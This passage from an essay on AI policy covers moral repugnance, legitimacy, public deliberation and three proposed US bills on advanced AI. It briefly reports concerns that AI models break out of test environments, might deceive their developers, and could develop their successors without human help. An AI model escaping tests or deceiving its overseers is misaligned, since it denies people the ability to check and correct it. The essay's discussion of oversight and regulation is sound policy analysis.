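The fourth step is the main problem, because Kass gives no test for telling wise repugnance from prejudice. Many white Americans once immediately felt horror at interracial marriage, and they too thought they were defending something precious. In 1972, Kass warned that making babies without sex would weaken the case for monogamous marriage. Millions of people have since been born through in vitro fertilization, and few people now find it revolting. He could reply that we have merely become hardened to it. But if he can say that whenever a repugnance fades, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a repugnance was mistaken.

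A modest version of the fifth step is still defensible. If a great many people recoil from something, that is a reason to examine it more carefully before going ahead. This reason is weaker for AI than for cloning, because most people don't recoil from most uses of AI.

### Nussbaum's case against disgust

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that disgust is a particularly bad guide for lawmakers. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argues that people are disgusted above all by reminders that they are animals who will decay and die, such as corpses and bodily waste. They then project the same qualities onto groups they want to keep at a distance. Her examples include antisemites' disgust at Jews and the disgust many people have felt at gay men.

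Nussbaum has a higher opinion of anger than of disgust, because an angry person claims that somebody has done harm, which other people can check, while a disgusted person claims only to feel contaminated. She therefore thinks that disgust alone can't justify a ban, except for nuisances such as a neighbour's stinking sewage. Dan Kahan, who later ran the nanotechnology experiment, has argued on the other side that disgust can serve good causes too, since people ought to find cruelty disgusting.

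Nussbaum's argument about disgust does not defeat most objections to AI, because disgust seems to play only a small part in them. Where the argument does apply, the people at risk from disgust are AI's users. For example, a man with an AI girlfriend is far more likely than the girlfriend to suffer from other people's disgust, and a legislator's disgust at him is not evidence about whether the relationship does any harm.

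### Can evolution discredit a moral intuition?

BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* (2025) summarizes a common complaint about Kass, that public policy should rest on reason and not on evolved responses to dangers such as spiders. The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have developed a more careful argument of this kind. It threatens many more intuitions than Nussbaum's argument does because it doesn't depend on disgust.

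Most people would switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to save the same five. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues reported that brain regions associated with emotion were more active when people considered harming someone at close quarters. Singer argued in 2005 that we evolved a strong aversion to shoving people, and none to flipping switches, because our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range. He thinks we should disregard the aversion, since the method of killing makes no moral difference.

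Greene later compared gut reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones. Good gut reactions have to come from evolution, culture or personal experience. People have had very little experience with machines that talk, so if Greene is right, our gut reactions to them are among the least reliable we have.

But an argument like this can remove a reason for thinking that something is wrong without showing that it is all right. It also relies on an intuition, as the philosopher Selim Berker pointed out in 2009. Brain scans don't show that the method of killing is morally irrelevant. Singer and Greene expect readers to find this obvious. Evolution also gave us our horror of pain, but we don't conclude from this that pain doesn't matter.

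Singer answers that some moral principles come from reason rather than evolution. One is that each person's good matters as much as anyone else's, a belief that can hardly have helped our ancestors have more children than their neighbours. But people seem to accept this principle because it strikes them as true on reflection, which is also how they come to accept many other intuitions. A 2009 Econlib post on Kass's essay argues instead that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases.

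Cost–benefit analysis also depends on moral intuitions. Jones's rule for when to switch off a dangerous AI takes the value of a year of life from people's own choices. Those choices can't show that making some people richer could compensate for killing others, so an economist who uses the rule has to rely on an intuition that this trade is acceptable.

Everyone in this debate relies on some intuitions, and it is hard to know which to trust. One reasonable test is whether people keep an intuition after they learn the facts, and another is whether it changes with details they consider irrelevant. Nadia could ask herself whether she would also have minded if her family had paid a stranger to write the eulogy, because if so, her objection was not about AI itself.

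### Roth: repugnance as a fact to plan around

Policymakers have to decide how to treat moral intuitions before philosophers agree about them. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, the economist Alvin Roth (2007) treats repugnance as a fact that policymakers have to plan around, much like a technological barrier. He studies transactions that some people want to make and others want to stop. In 1998, for example, Californians voted by 60% to 40% to ban restaurants from selling horse meat because they didn't want anybody to eat horses. The ban had nothing to do with food safety, and people could still kill horses for other purposes.

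Roth's main example is kidney transplants. Thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for one, but federal law forbids paying donors. He and his colleagues helped design exchanges for patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood type. Two such patients swap donors, who are not paid. In 2006 a medical journal published a report on these swaps in the same issue as a proposal to pay donors a modest sum. An editorial discussed the "moral cost" of the proposal, but nobody objected to the swaps.

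A clever design can sometimes achieve part of a practice's benefit without provoking repugnance. With AI, that may mean assisting people instead of replacing them. Friis and Riley's respondents accepted AI assistance in far more occupations than they did automation.

Roth warns that repugnance is hard to predict. Many places ban dwarf tossing, while wife carrying has a world championship. Repugnance can also fade, as it did for life insurance and lending at interest, or grow, as it did for buying and selling slaves. A government therefore can't assume it knows whether the public will get used to AI companions. Interested parties can also exploit other people's repugnance. For example, lawyers who call AI judges abhorrent may be partly protecting their own income.

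A government can use Roth's approach to predict how much resistance to expect, but not to judge whether the resistance is justified. Someone who believes that no machine should send a person to prison wants an answer to that objection, and may feel insulted by a workaround. Roth does think economists and their opponents should argue with each other, and that understanding repugnance helps them separate the factual questions, such as whether paying some donors would put off unpaid ones, from the rest. He quotes a participant in a discussion of transplant ethics who noticed that people who think carefully about organ sales get past their first reaction. Some then support a market, and others still oppose it, but for deeper reasons.

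### Should opponents of AI moralize less?

Psychologists and their readers argued about a similar question in 2026, after the research on the moralization of AI. In the abstract for a June talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht says that moralization makes people ignore evidence and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict". He thinks people should moralize as little as possible, and that when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence about consequences. He accepts that some fixed principles are necessary, but points out that someone who condemns homosexuality on principle has made that view impossible to refute.

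The example is a good one, but slavery supports the opposite conclusion. An abolitionist who refused to hear about slavery's economic benefits was as insensitive to consequences as Dev is, and we admire her for it. A refusal to bargain is therefore poor evidence of whether a person is right. Inzlicht also assumes that the question about AI is empirical. That is true of whether a chatbot gives accurate medical advice, but whether it should hear confessions is at best partly an empirical question.

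Oldemburgo de Mello, who led the research, complained in June that AI's fiercest critics were staying out of the conversations that matter. She doesn't want them to stop moralizing. People with extreme political views often know the most about politics, so strong feeling and knowledge can go together. She thinks accuracy matters more for critics than for companies, because companies have money and lobbyists and can brush off a critic who gets the facts wrong. An illustrator with a good case about copyright, for instance, may lose her audience by exaggerating how much water chatbots use. In August, Oldemburgo de Mello granted that rejecting AI on principle could be reasonable, but asked whether it is, given what we know about AI and about moralization.

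One reader of the June essay replied that people may turn to moral language because nobody listens to anything else. This reader complained that when the Pope raised moral concerns about AI, an investor answered that government was the real danger and an economist interpreted the Pope's concerns as a bid for status. Another reader objected that the studies didn't show whether critics were harder to bring into discussions than companies, which might care more about profit than responsibility.

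The second objection is correct, because the studies covered only the public and the news. The first is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. The surge in moral headlines came so soon after ChatGPT's launch that there had been little time to ignore the critics. Artists had been complaining about image generators for longer, though, and headlines mostly reflect what journalists think. A fairer test would give some opponents a real say in how their employer or school uses AI, and see whether they moralize it less than opponents who had none. Even if they did, being ignored would explain why opponents moralize AI but wouldn't make their claims any truer.

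### Dignity without disgust

Pope Leo XIV objects to some uses of AI on grounds other than disgust. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Pope Leo XIII defended industrial workers' rights.

The Catholic argument from dignity starts from the claim that every human being has a worth that doesn't depend on talent, health or usefulness. *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 Vatican document on AI, bases this claim on the belief that God made people in his own image. Immanuel Kant defended a similar idea by appealing to people's capacity for reason. If the claim is true, a machine can outperform someone at everything without reducing that person's worth. But other people can still fail to respect that worth,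 for example by letting a system decide someone's fate when nobody will answer for the decision. In October, Pope Leo told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026).

Nussbaum's criticism doesn't apply to this argument, because people can accept it without feeling contaminated. The argument also allows most uses of AI. Leo calls AI a "valuable tool that requires vigilance", and a column in the Oman Observer quotes a critic who asked why a pope couldn't call for "an age of resistance to AI" instead.

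The argument's weakness is that people disagree about what dignity requires. Roth describes a Frenchman with dwarfism who earned his living by letting people throw him. When the authorities banned this as an affront to human dignity, he replied that dignity consists in having a job. A United Nations committee sided with France. Religious authorities also disagree about selling organs. Pope John Paul II taught that this violates the dignity of the person, while Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach held that someone who sells a kidney to save a life does a good deed, though he thought a community should search its soul if it lets anyone become so desperate.

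### If the machine were perfect

Americans rate AI judges, therapists and clergy among the most repugnant uses of AI. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* quotes Friis and Riley's explanation that people have lasting beliefs about "dignity, care, and meaning". One can test such objections by imagining a machine that does the job perfectly and asking how much of the objection remains.

A perfect AI judge would convict only the guilty and explain its reasons clearly. There seems to be little to object to when such a judge decides a question like who fired the gun. Suppose human judges wrongly convict 20 of every 1,000 defendants, and the AI would convict none of those 20. Anyone who insists on a human judge should explain to those people what they gained from having one.

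Sentencing differs from establishing the facts of a case because people disagree about how much mercy a young burglar deserves. Someone would have to choose the AI's values before anybody could call its sentences perfect. Even then, one could hold that whoever takes away a person's freedom should be accountable for it and know what losing it means. Human oversight would partly meet this objection. But a human who overrules a machine that is always right about the facts can only introduce mistakes, so it may be best to let the machine establish the facts and have a person decide the sentence.

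It isn't clear what "perfect" means for an AI companion. Inzlicht summarizes an argument by the neuroscientist Anat Perry that AI can produce empathic words but can't feel empathy, because it isn't conscious. Perry adds that people's attention makes us feel special because they are often tired and busy, whereas a machine with unlimited patience gives up nothing when it listens. *Against Frictionless AI*, a paper Inzlicht co-wrote, argues that AI may remove the effort that makes thinking, writing and social life worthwhile, according to Decoding the Gurus' *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (2026). On this view, a companion is worse if it never disappoints anyone.

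Engineers could build an AI companion that disagrees and sometimes wants to be left alone, which would answer the worry about effort but not about empathy. If they somehow made it conscious, it might really care about its user. But they would then have created a being to love a customer it couldn't leave, which seems worse than the original problem.

These are serious reasons not to want an AI companion, but they are weak reasons for banning one. If the companion is perfect, its user is happier and nobody else is worse off. The people most likely to support a ban already have friends and would lose nothing by it. Roth quotes a similar complaint about kidney sales, that the repugnance of "the rich and healthy" can't justify taking away the last hope of the dying. The case is much better for forbidding companies to tell users that an unfeeling machine loves them.

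Whether moral intuitions should carry weight in policy on AI-led worship depends on the religion. In 2023, more than 300 people in Fürth, Germany, attended a Protestant service led by avatars on a screen and largely written by ChatGPT. Some complained that the avatars spoke in a monotone. Engineers can fix that, but they may not be able to address one woman's complaint that the service had no heart and no soul.

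In Catholic doctrine only an ordained priest can consecrate bread and wine, so a machine that recited the Mass flawlessly would consecrate nothing. Jewish law holds that a person who has no duty to pray can't fulfil that duty for others, and a machine presumably has no such duty. Better performance wouldn't answer either objection. But these objections carry weight only for people who accept the doctrines behind them, and another congregation might see a sermon as teaching and welcome a machine that does it well. Each congregation can decide for itself whether to use AI clergy, and a government ban would impose one view of worship on all of them.

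## Making rules that people who disagree can accept as legitimate

Each congregation can decide for itself about AI clergy. But a country needs one rule on whether a company may release a model that could help someone build a weapon, and that rule also applies to people who dislike it. The best way to make the rule depends on what people disagree about.

### Tornadoes and abortion

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described two extremes of group decision-making in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In the first, fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado may be heading their way. They all want to survive, so they need to know where it is and where it's going. If a reliable report says it's coming, they go down to the basement without a vote. Pielke then imagines the same people deciding whether to allow abortion in their community. More information won't produce agreement, because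 they want different things. They will have to bargain, vote or find a compromise.

Ann and Ben are more like the people waiting for the tornado. They could choose a test or a dated forecast that would show how much a slowdown reduces the risk of catastrophe. They should choose it before either sees the result, because people are good at finding faults in a study that went against them.

Value disagreements call for other procedures. Bargaining works if each side has something the other wants, as when a union accepts new software in return for job guarantees. Letting each place set its own rules works if the effects stay local. Voting works if everyone needs the same rule and bargaining has failed. Deliberation, in which ordinary people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving an opinion, helps most when people haven't yet thought much about what they want. None of these is likely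 to satisfy Dev, who may take an offer of compensation as an insult. He might settle for an exemption, such as a right to see a human doctor.

The dispute over extinction meets only one of the two conditions for what Pielke calls tornado politics, which requires shared goals and fairly certain facts. Nearly everyone wants to live, but one group of forecasters puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%. Protection would also require large sacrifices. Until the forecasts improve, people have to decide how much to give up to guard against a danger that may not exist, which is partly a question of values.

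### When more science makes a dispute worse

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that calling for more research can prolong a dispute over values. Different disciplines study different parts of the world, and each tends to produce sound findings that support one side. On genetically modified crops, for example, molecular biologists and ecologists studied different things and worried about them to different degrees. More research gave both sides more sound science to quote, and nobody had to say what kind of farming they wanted. Sarewitz thinks people should argue openly about their values first, and then ask scientists how to achieve what they have agreed on.

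The same could easily happen with AI tutors. Suppose economists find that pupils with an AI tutor get higher marks, and psychologists find that they have fewer friends. A school board could commission more studies of each kind and be no closer to a decision, because it hasn't settled how much loss of friendship it would accept for better marks.

A drawback of Sarewitz's advice is that people who commit to a side before they know the facts may find it hard to change their minds. Science also did much to end the dispute over the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though it helped that hardly anyone was attached to those chemicals and that manufacturers found substitutes. If Ann and Ben followed Sarewitz's advice, they would spend an evening discussing their values and discover that they shared them.

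### Accepted, or rightly binding?

A rule is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people subject to it accept it as binding, and in the normative sense if it is actually binding on them. A survey can measure only the first kind of legitimacy. Many white southerners refused to accept the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but the Court was entitled to make it. Conversely, a government could win wide acceptance for a bad AI law by lying about it.

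John Rawls gave an influential account of legitimacy in the normative sense in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He observes that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about God and how to live, yet the state forces its laws on all of them. Rawls concludes that the state's most basic laws are legitimate only if it can justify them with reasons it can expect all reasonable citizens to accept. Philosophers call this public justification.

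A ban on AI priests fails this test if it rests on Catholic doctrine, because a Baptist has no reason to accept that doctrine. A rule that chatbots mustn't pass themselves off as human does better, because almost everyone has an interest in knowing what they are talking to. Pope Leo could still argue for human judges by saying that God made people in his own image, as long as someone also offered a reason that an atheist could share, such as accountability.

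Rawls meant his test for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, not for every regulation. It probably applies to whether a machine may send someone to prison, but probably not to how quickly a company must report a software fault.

He also allowed citizens to rely on scientific conclusions only when these are "not controversial". This is hard to apply to AI, because a strict reader might exclude both Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe and Yann LeCun's estimate of zero. Excluding both wouldn't settle the matter in favour of the companies, because letting them continue also exposes people to a risk that some of them reject. But a legislature can start from the fact that informed people disagree about the danger, which neither man can deny.

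Critics of Rawls complain that his theory depends too heavily on who counts as reasonable. If a philosopher can exclude Dev for refusing to compromise, it is less of an achievement to find reasons that all the other citizens accept.

### Do fair procedures win over the losers?

In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the law and their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people cared about how officials treated them as well as whether they got what they wanted. Those who felt that officials had listened, stayed neutral and shown respect were more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate. People who held that view were more likely to obey the law, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of punishment.

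People who already like the police may think that whatever the police do is fair. Experiments testing this have had mixed results. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had Australian officers follow a more courteous and informative script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, and drivers thought better of the police. A similar experiment in Scotland left drivers less satisfied.

Linda Skitka, whose scale of moral conviction appeared earlier, thinks fair procedures have much less influence on people who see the outcome as a matter of right and wrong. She, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle surveyed Americans before and after a 2006 Supreme Court ruling that let stand Oregon's law allowing doctors to help terminally ill patients die. Although the procedure was the same for everyone, the strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide predicted whether they thought the outcome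 was fair and accepted it, and whether their view of the Court's legitimacy rose or fell.

Jaime Napier and Tyler reanalysed some of Skitka's earlier data in 2008 and argued that fair procedures still mattered to people with strong moral convictions. In reply, Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen claimed only that moral convictions "often" override concerns about procedure. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because, when people rate a procedure after learning the result, their feelings about the result may affect the rating.

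Tyler and Skitka disagree less than it first seems, because most people who contest a parking fine have no moral conviction about parking. A fair hearing should help make AI rules acceptable to the many people who would change their minds about automation if the machines were better. It will probably do less for those who say nothing would change their minds, who make up about 3% to 22% of Americans, depending on the use. Even so, Dev can obey a law he thinks is wrong, and he has more reason to obey it if he had a real chance to defeat it.

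The US government's handling of new AI models in 2026 fell short of fair procedure. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the Trump administration approved a general release. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI criticizes ad hoc federal action without due process and calls for legislation as soon as possible. Someone could agree with every decision the administration made and still object that it made them without a published standard or a hearing.

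### One rule, several reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that courts and legislatures often work because people settle on a rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to tell how people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of human rights but said they could do so only if nobody asked them why.

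In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI, arguing that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could support many of the same policies without first resolving their dispute. For example, an ethics researcher may want outsiders to inspect a company's models because the models might treat job applicants unfairly, while a safety researcher may want the same inspections because the models might deceive their developers.

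Members of Congress can also support the same bill for different reasons. In November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill on advanced AI. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, likes that the bill gives companies clear rules and leaves room for Utah to add its own. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, points to recent incidents and experts' warnings. These reasons are compatible, which makes this a fairly easy case of agreement.

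The FRONTIER Act, another bill on advanced AI, shows how such an agreement can break down. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan, who said she was motivated by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced that three Republicans and three Democrats had introduced the act in July. The act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on several aspects of catastrophic risk.

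Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Obernolte had spent months trying to override state laws, so it wouldn't be surprising if he lost interest in a bill that doesn't do that, though he may have other objections.

New facts can also break up a coalition, as when Ann stops supporting the slowdown after reading a study that Dev ignores. And a regulator eventually has to interpret the rule. If Congress requires "meaningful" human oversight, and half its members wanted to prevent disasters while the other half wanted to protect jobs, the regulator can't use a shared purpose to decide what counts as "meaningful".

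Sunstein accepts that some questions need a deeper argument. An agreement that doesn't include reasons can also exclude people whom nobody needed to persuade. Rawls would also object, at least about basic laws, that citizens who support a law only for private reasons haven't justified it to each other.

### What public deliberation on AI has achieved

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Organizers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing material, let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again. The best versions also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss five national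 issues over a long weekend. Compared with a control group, Democrats and Republicans moved much closer together on policy and became less hostile to each other.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that deliberation can reduce polarization on complicated policies, but that this finding doesn't extend to symbolic issues that are mainly about identity. Rules on testing AI models look more like complicated policies, but AI art and AI priests could be symbolic issues.

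Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method on AI several times. In 2023 it worked with Meta on a forum about chatbots, which had 1,545 participants according to *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. The participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most were content for chatbots to behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot.

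In a national deliberation in India, 1,068 people answered the opening survey. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that they were most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. There were 570 people in the deliberating and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after the deliberation. If those who finished liked AI more than those who dropped out, some of the apparent change in opinion may be due to the dropouts rather than to people changing their minds.

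Some exercises borrow only part of the method. For *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), researchers asked people before and after online dialogues whether the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose each time. In another dialogue, support for a proposed policy rose after participants had considered each of its clauses. The paper calls this "basic evidence" that participation changes minds. The evidence is limited, because people who have just spent time giving their opinions may conclude that such opinions are valuable.

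In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans suggested principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The principles they favoured overlapped by about half with those Anthropic had written. Anthropic then trained one small model on each set. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Participants voted without discussing the principles, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have thought after discussing them.

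Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator. Members of a small group each write an opinion, and the machine drafts a statement that they might all support. They then criticize the draft, and the machine revises it. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points.

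That is a respectable result, but the topics were mostly ordinary British political questions. People can also agree on a well-written statement and still vote differently. Anyone who thinks machines shouldn't judge people may not want a machine to write down what their group believes.

The newest exercises are larger, or closer to government and industry. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. Participants widely wanted transparency, explanations and a way to challenge automated decisions, but their preferences varied by region and culture. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes an online deliberation in November 2025 in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act for their users. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal were among the companies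 that helped organize it.

Companies that pay for a deliberation can influence it without cheating, because they help choose the question. The two guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that people should use agents. Dev could attend every session without anyone asking him about his objection.

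### Who has to listen?

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that even a perfect deliberative poll shows only what the public would think if it were better informed. The millions of people who didn't take part haven't heard the arguments or agreed to anything, so a government needs some further reason to act on the result, such as a vote.

Ireland provided an example on abortion, the same issue Pielke used. In 2016 and 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 people discussed it over five weekends and recommended much more liberal laws. Parliament then took up the question, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by about 66% to 34%. Many opponents still think abortion is wrong, but they had the chance to vote on the change.

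No exercise on AI has had an equally clear effect, though one in Taiwan comes closest. In March 2024 about 450 citizens deliberated online about false information, including fake advertisements made with AI. That summer the parliament passed a law that made online platforms more responsible for fraudulent advertisements. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister during the deliberation, credits it with shaping the law. But scam advertisements were already very unpopular, so the government might well have acted anyway.

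Companies have changed some of their own rules. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about people with disabilities to the list it used to train Claude 3, and credited Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI changed parts of its written rules for chatbots in 2025 after asking more than 1,000 people to judge chatbots' answers. These changes affect a great many users, but the companies chose which suggestions to adopt and can reverse their decisions at any time.

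City and state governments have begun to experiment too. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that Washington, D.C., used a platform in city proceedings in July 2025. The platform has a chatbot that asks people about their views. The city's use of the platform does not show that it changed any decision.

California invited all its residents to give their views online about AI and work (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). In a planned second phase, a smaller group selected to reflect the state's workforce would discuss policy in live forums. This group matters because people who volunteer for an online consultation about AI are probably more worried or more enthusiastic about it than those who don't.

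According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*, an executive order of 21 May 2026 directs state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable". Agencies would have to look for ways to use the findings, but they would decide what was practicable. A stronger version would require agencies to publish their reasons whenever they rejected a recommendation. Participants whose recommendations were rejected would then at least know why, which Tyler's research suggests has some value.

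### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI to consider: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The table sorts their main provisions by what people would probably disagree about most. The sorting is a judgment, and some rows could be sorted differently. One provision comes from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

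| Provision | Bill | Chief disagreement | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of advanced models | All three | Facts: do the tests detect the danger? | Published methods, with rival teams testing the same model |
| Government evaluators inside companies, or independent organizations | SAFE uses the government, the others independent organizations | Mostly facts: who finds more problems? | A trial in which both examine the same models |
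| Power to block a dangerous model | All three | Facts: is this model dangerous? | A hearing on the evidence, with a right of appeal |
| Approval before every release | MONITOR | Values: who should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear? | A vote in Congress |
| A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | FRONTIER (July) | Values: how much risk is worth taking? | Public deliberation, then a limit that Congress sets |
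| Developers are liable for unintended actions that their models take against others | SAFE | Both: who should pay, and does liability make companies careful? | Bargaining, then a review of actual claims |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE | Both: does slower growth reduce the risk, and what is it worth? | Dated forecasts, a vote and an expiry date |
| States may pass stronger laws | All three | Mostly values: who should decide? | Local variation |

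The evaluations should be the easiest provision to agree on, because hardly anyone wants to release a model that helps terrorists, but nobody yet knows how to do all of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI plan because the methods it relies on to measure severe risks don't yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* treats the lack of tests as a reason to license private organizations rather than just give government testers more money. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would accept either, but points out that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of only $15 million.

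Because a vote can't establish whether private or government testers are better, Congress could have both examine the same ten models, including some with faults the organizers planted, and count how many faults each group finds.

The requirement that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk seems like something else a tester could check. The July FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A government-licensed private organization would assess whether each of the biggest developers had reduced this risk enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh it.

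Suppose two assessors agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident that kills 20,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss is

20 × $13 million = $260 million

One assessor approves the model if it will bring benefits worth $1 billion. The other rejects it, either because they think 20,000 deaths in one day are much worse than 20,000 deaths in scattered accidents, or because the victims never agreed to the risk. The two agree on every fact, so further tests of the model wouldn't settle their disagreement. A private contractor making this choice would in effect be deciding how much risk Americans must accept.

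Congress could avoid this by setting the limit itself. Dutch flood policy works much like this. Its basic standard is that nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying in a flood, and engineers work out how strong each dike has to be to meet it. Estimating the chance of an AI disaster is far harder than estimating the chance of a flood, so an AI limit would also need a rule for cases where experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold. Choosing the limit is a good subject for a deliberative poll, because few people have a fixed view of it and it is hard to understand in ten minutes.

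Limits on the growth of capabilities need both kinds of procedure. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and follow such limits and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. About 8 in 10 Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but CAISI can't work out from that figure what rate of growth is too fast. Ann and Ben would disagree over how much a limit reduces the risk, while Cara and Ben would disagree over the medicines it might delay.

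Better measurement would help Ann and Ben. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate proposal from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems are developing their successors without human help, and would let government evaluators ask companies for their internal figures. Congress would still have to decide how much delay to accept. It could pass a limit that expires after two years and publish in advance what it expects the limit to achieve, so that members could check those forecasts before renewing it.

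Local variation is the least convincing entry in the table. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). States can sensibly differ over AI therapists, since one used in Utah mostly affects people in Utah. But if a model helps someone attack the power grid, the damage won't stay in one state. And if a company sells the same model everywhere, the strictest large state may set the rule for the others. Maloy values Utah's freedom to go further than Congress, but that freedom is less useful to a Utahn who thinks California's rules go too far.

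Fair procedure matters most when the government can block a model, because it could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The July FRONTIER Act covers much of what Tyler's interviewees cared about. The Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order and justify it at a quick hearing if the company demanded one, and courts could review the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger.

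The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, has a timing problem. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The Secretary could therefore stop a model more than a year before most of the bill's system for judging models was in place. Even if the order were justified, the company and its customers would have good reason to ask what it was based on.
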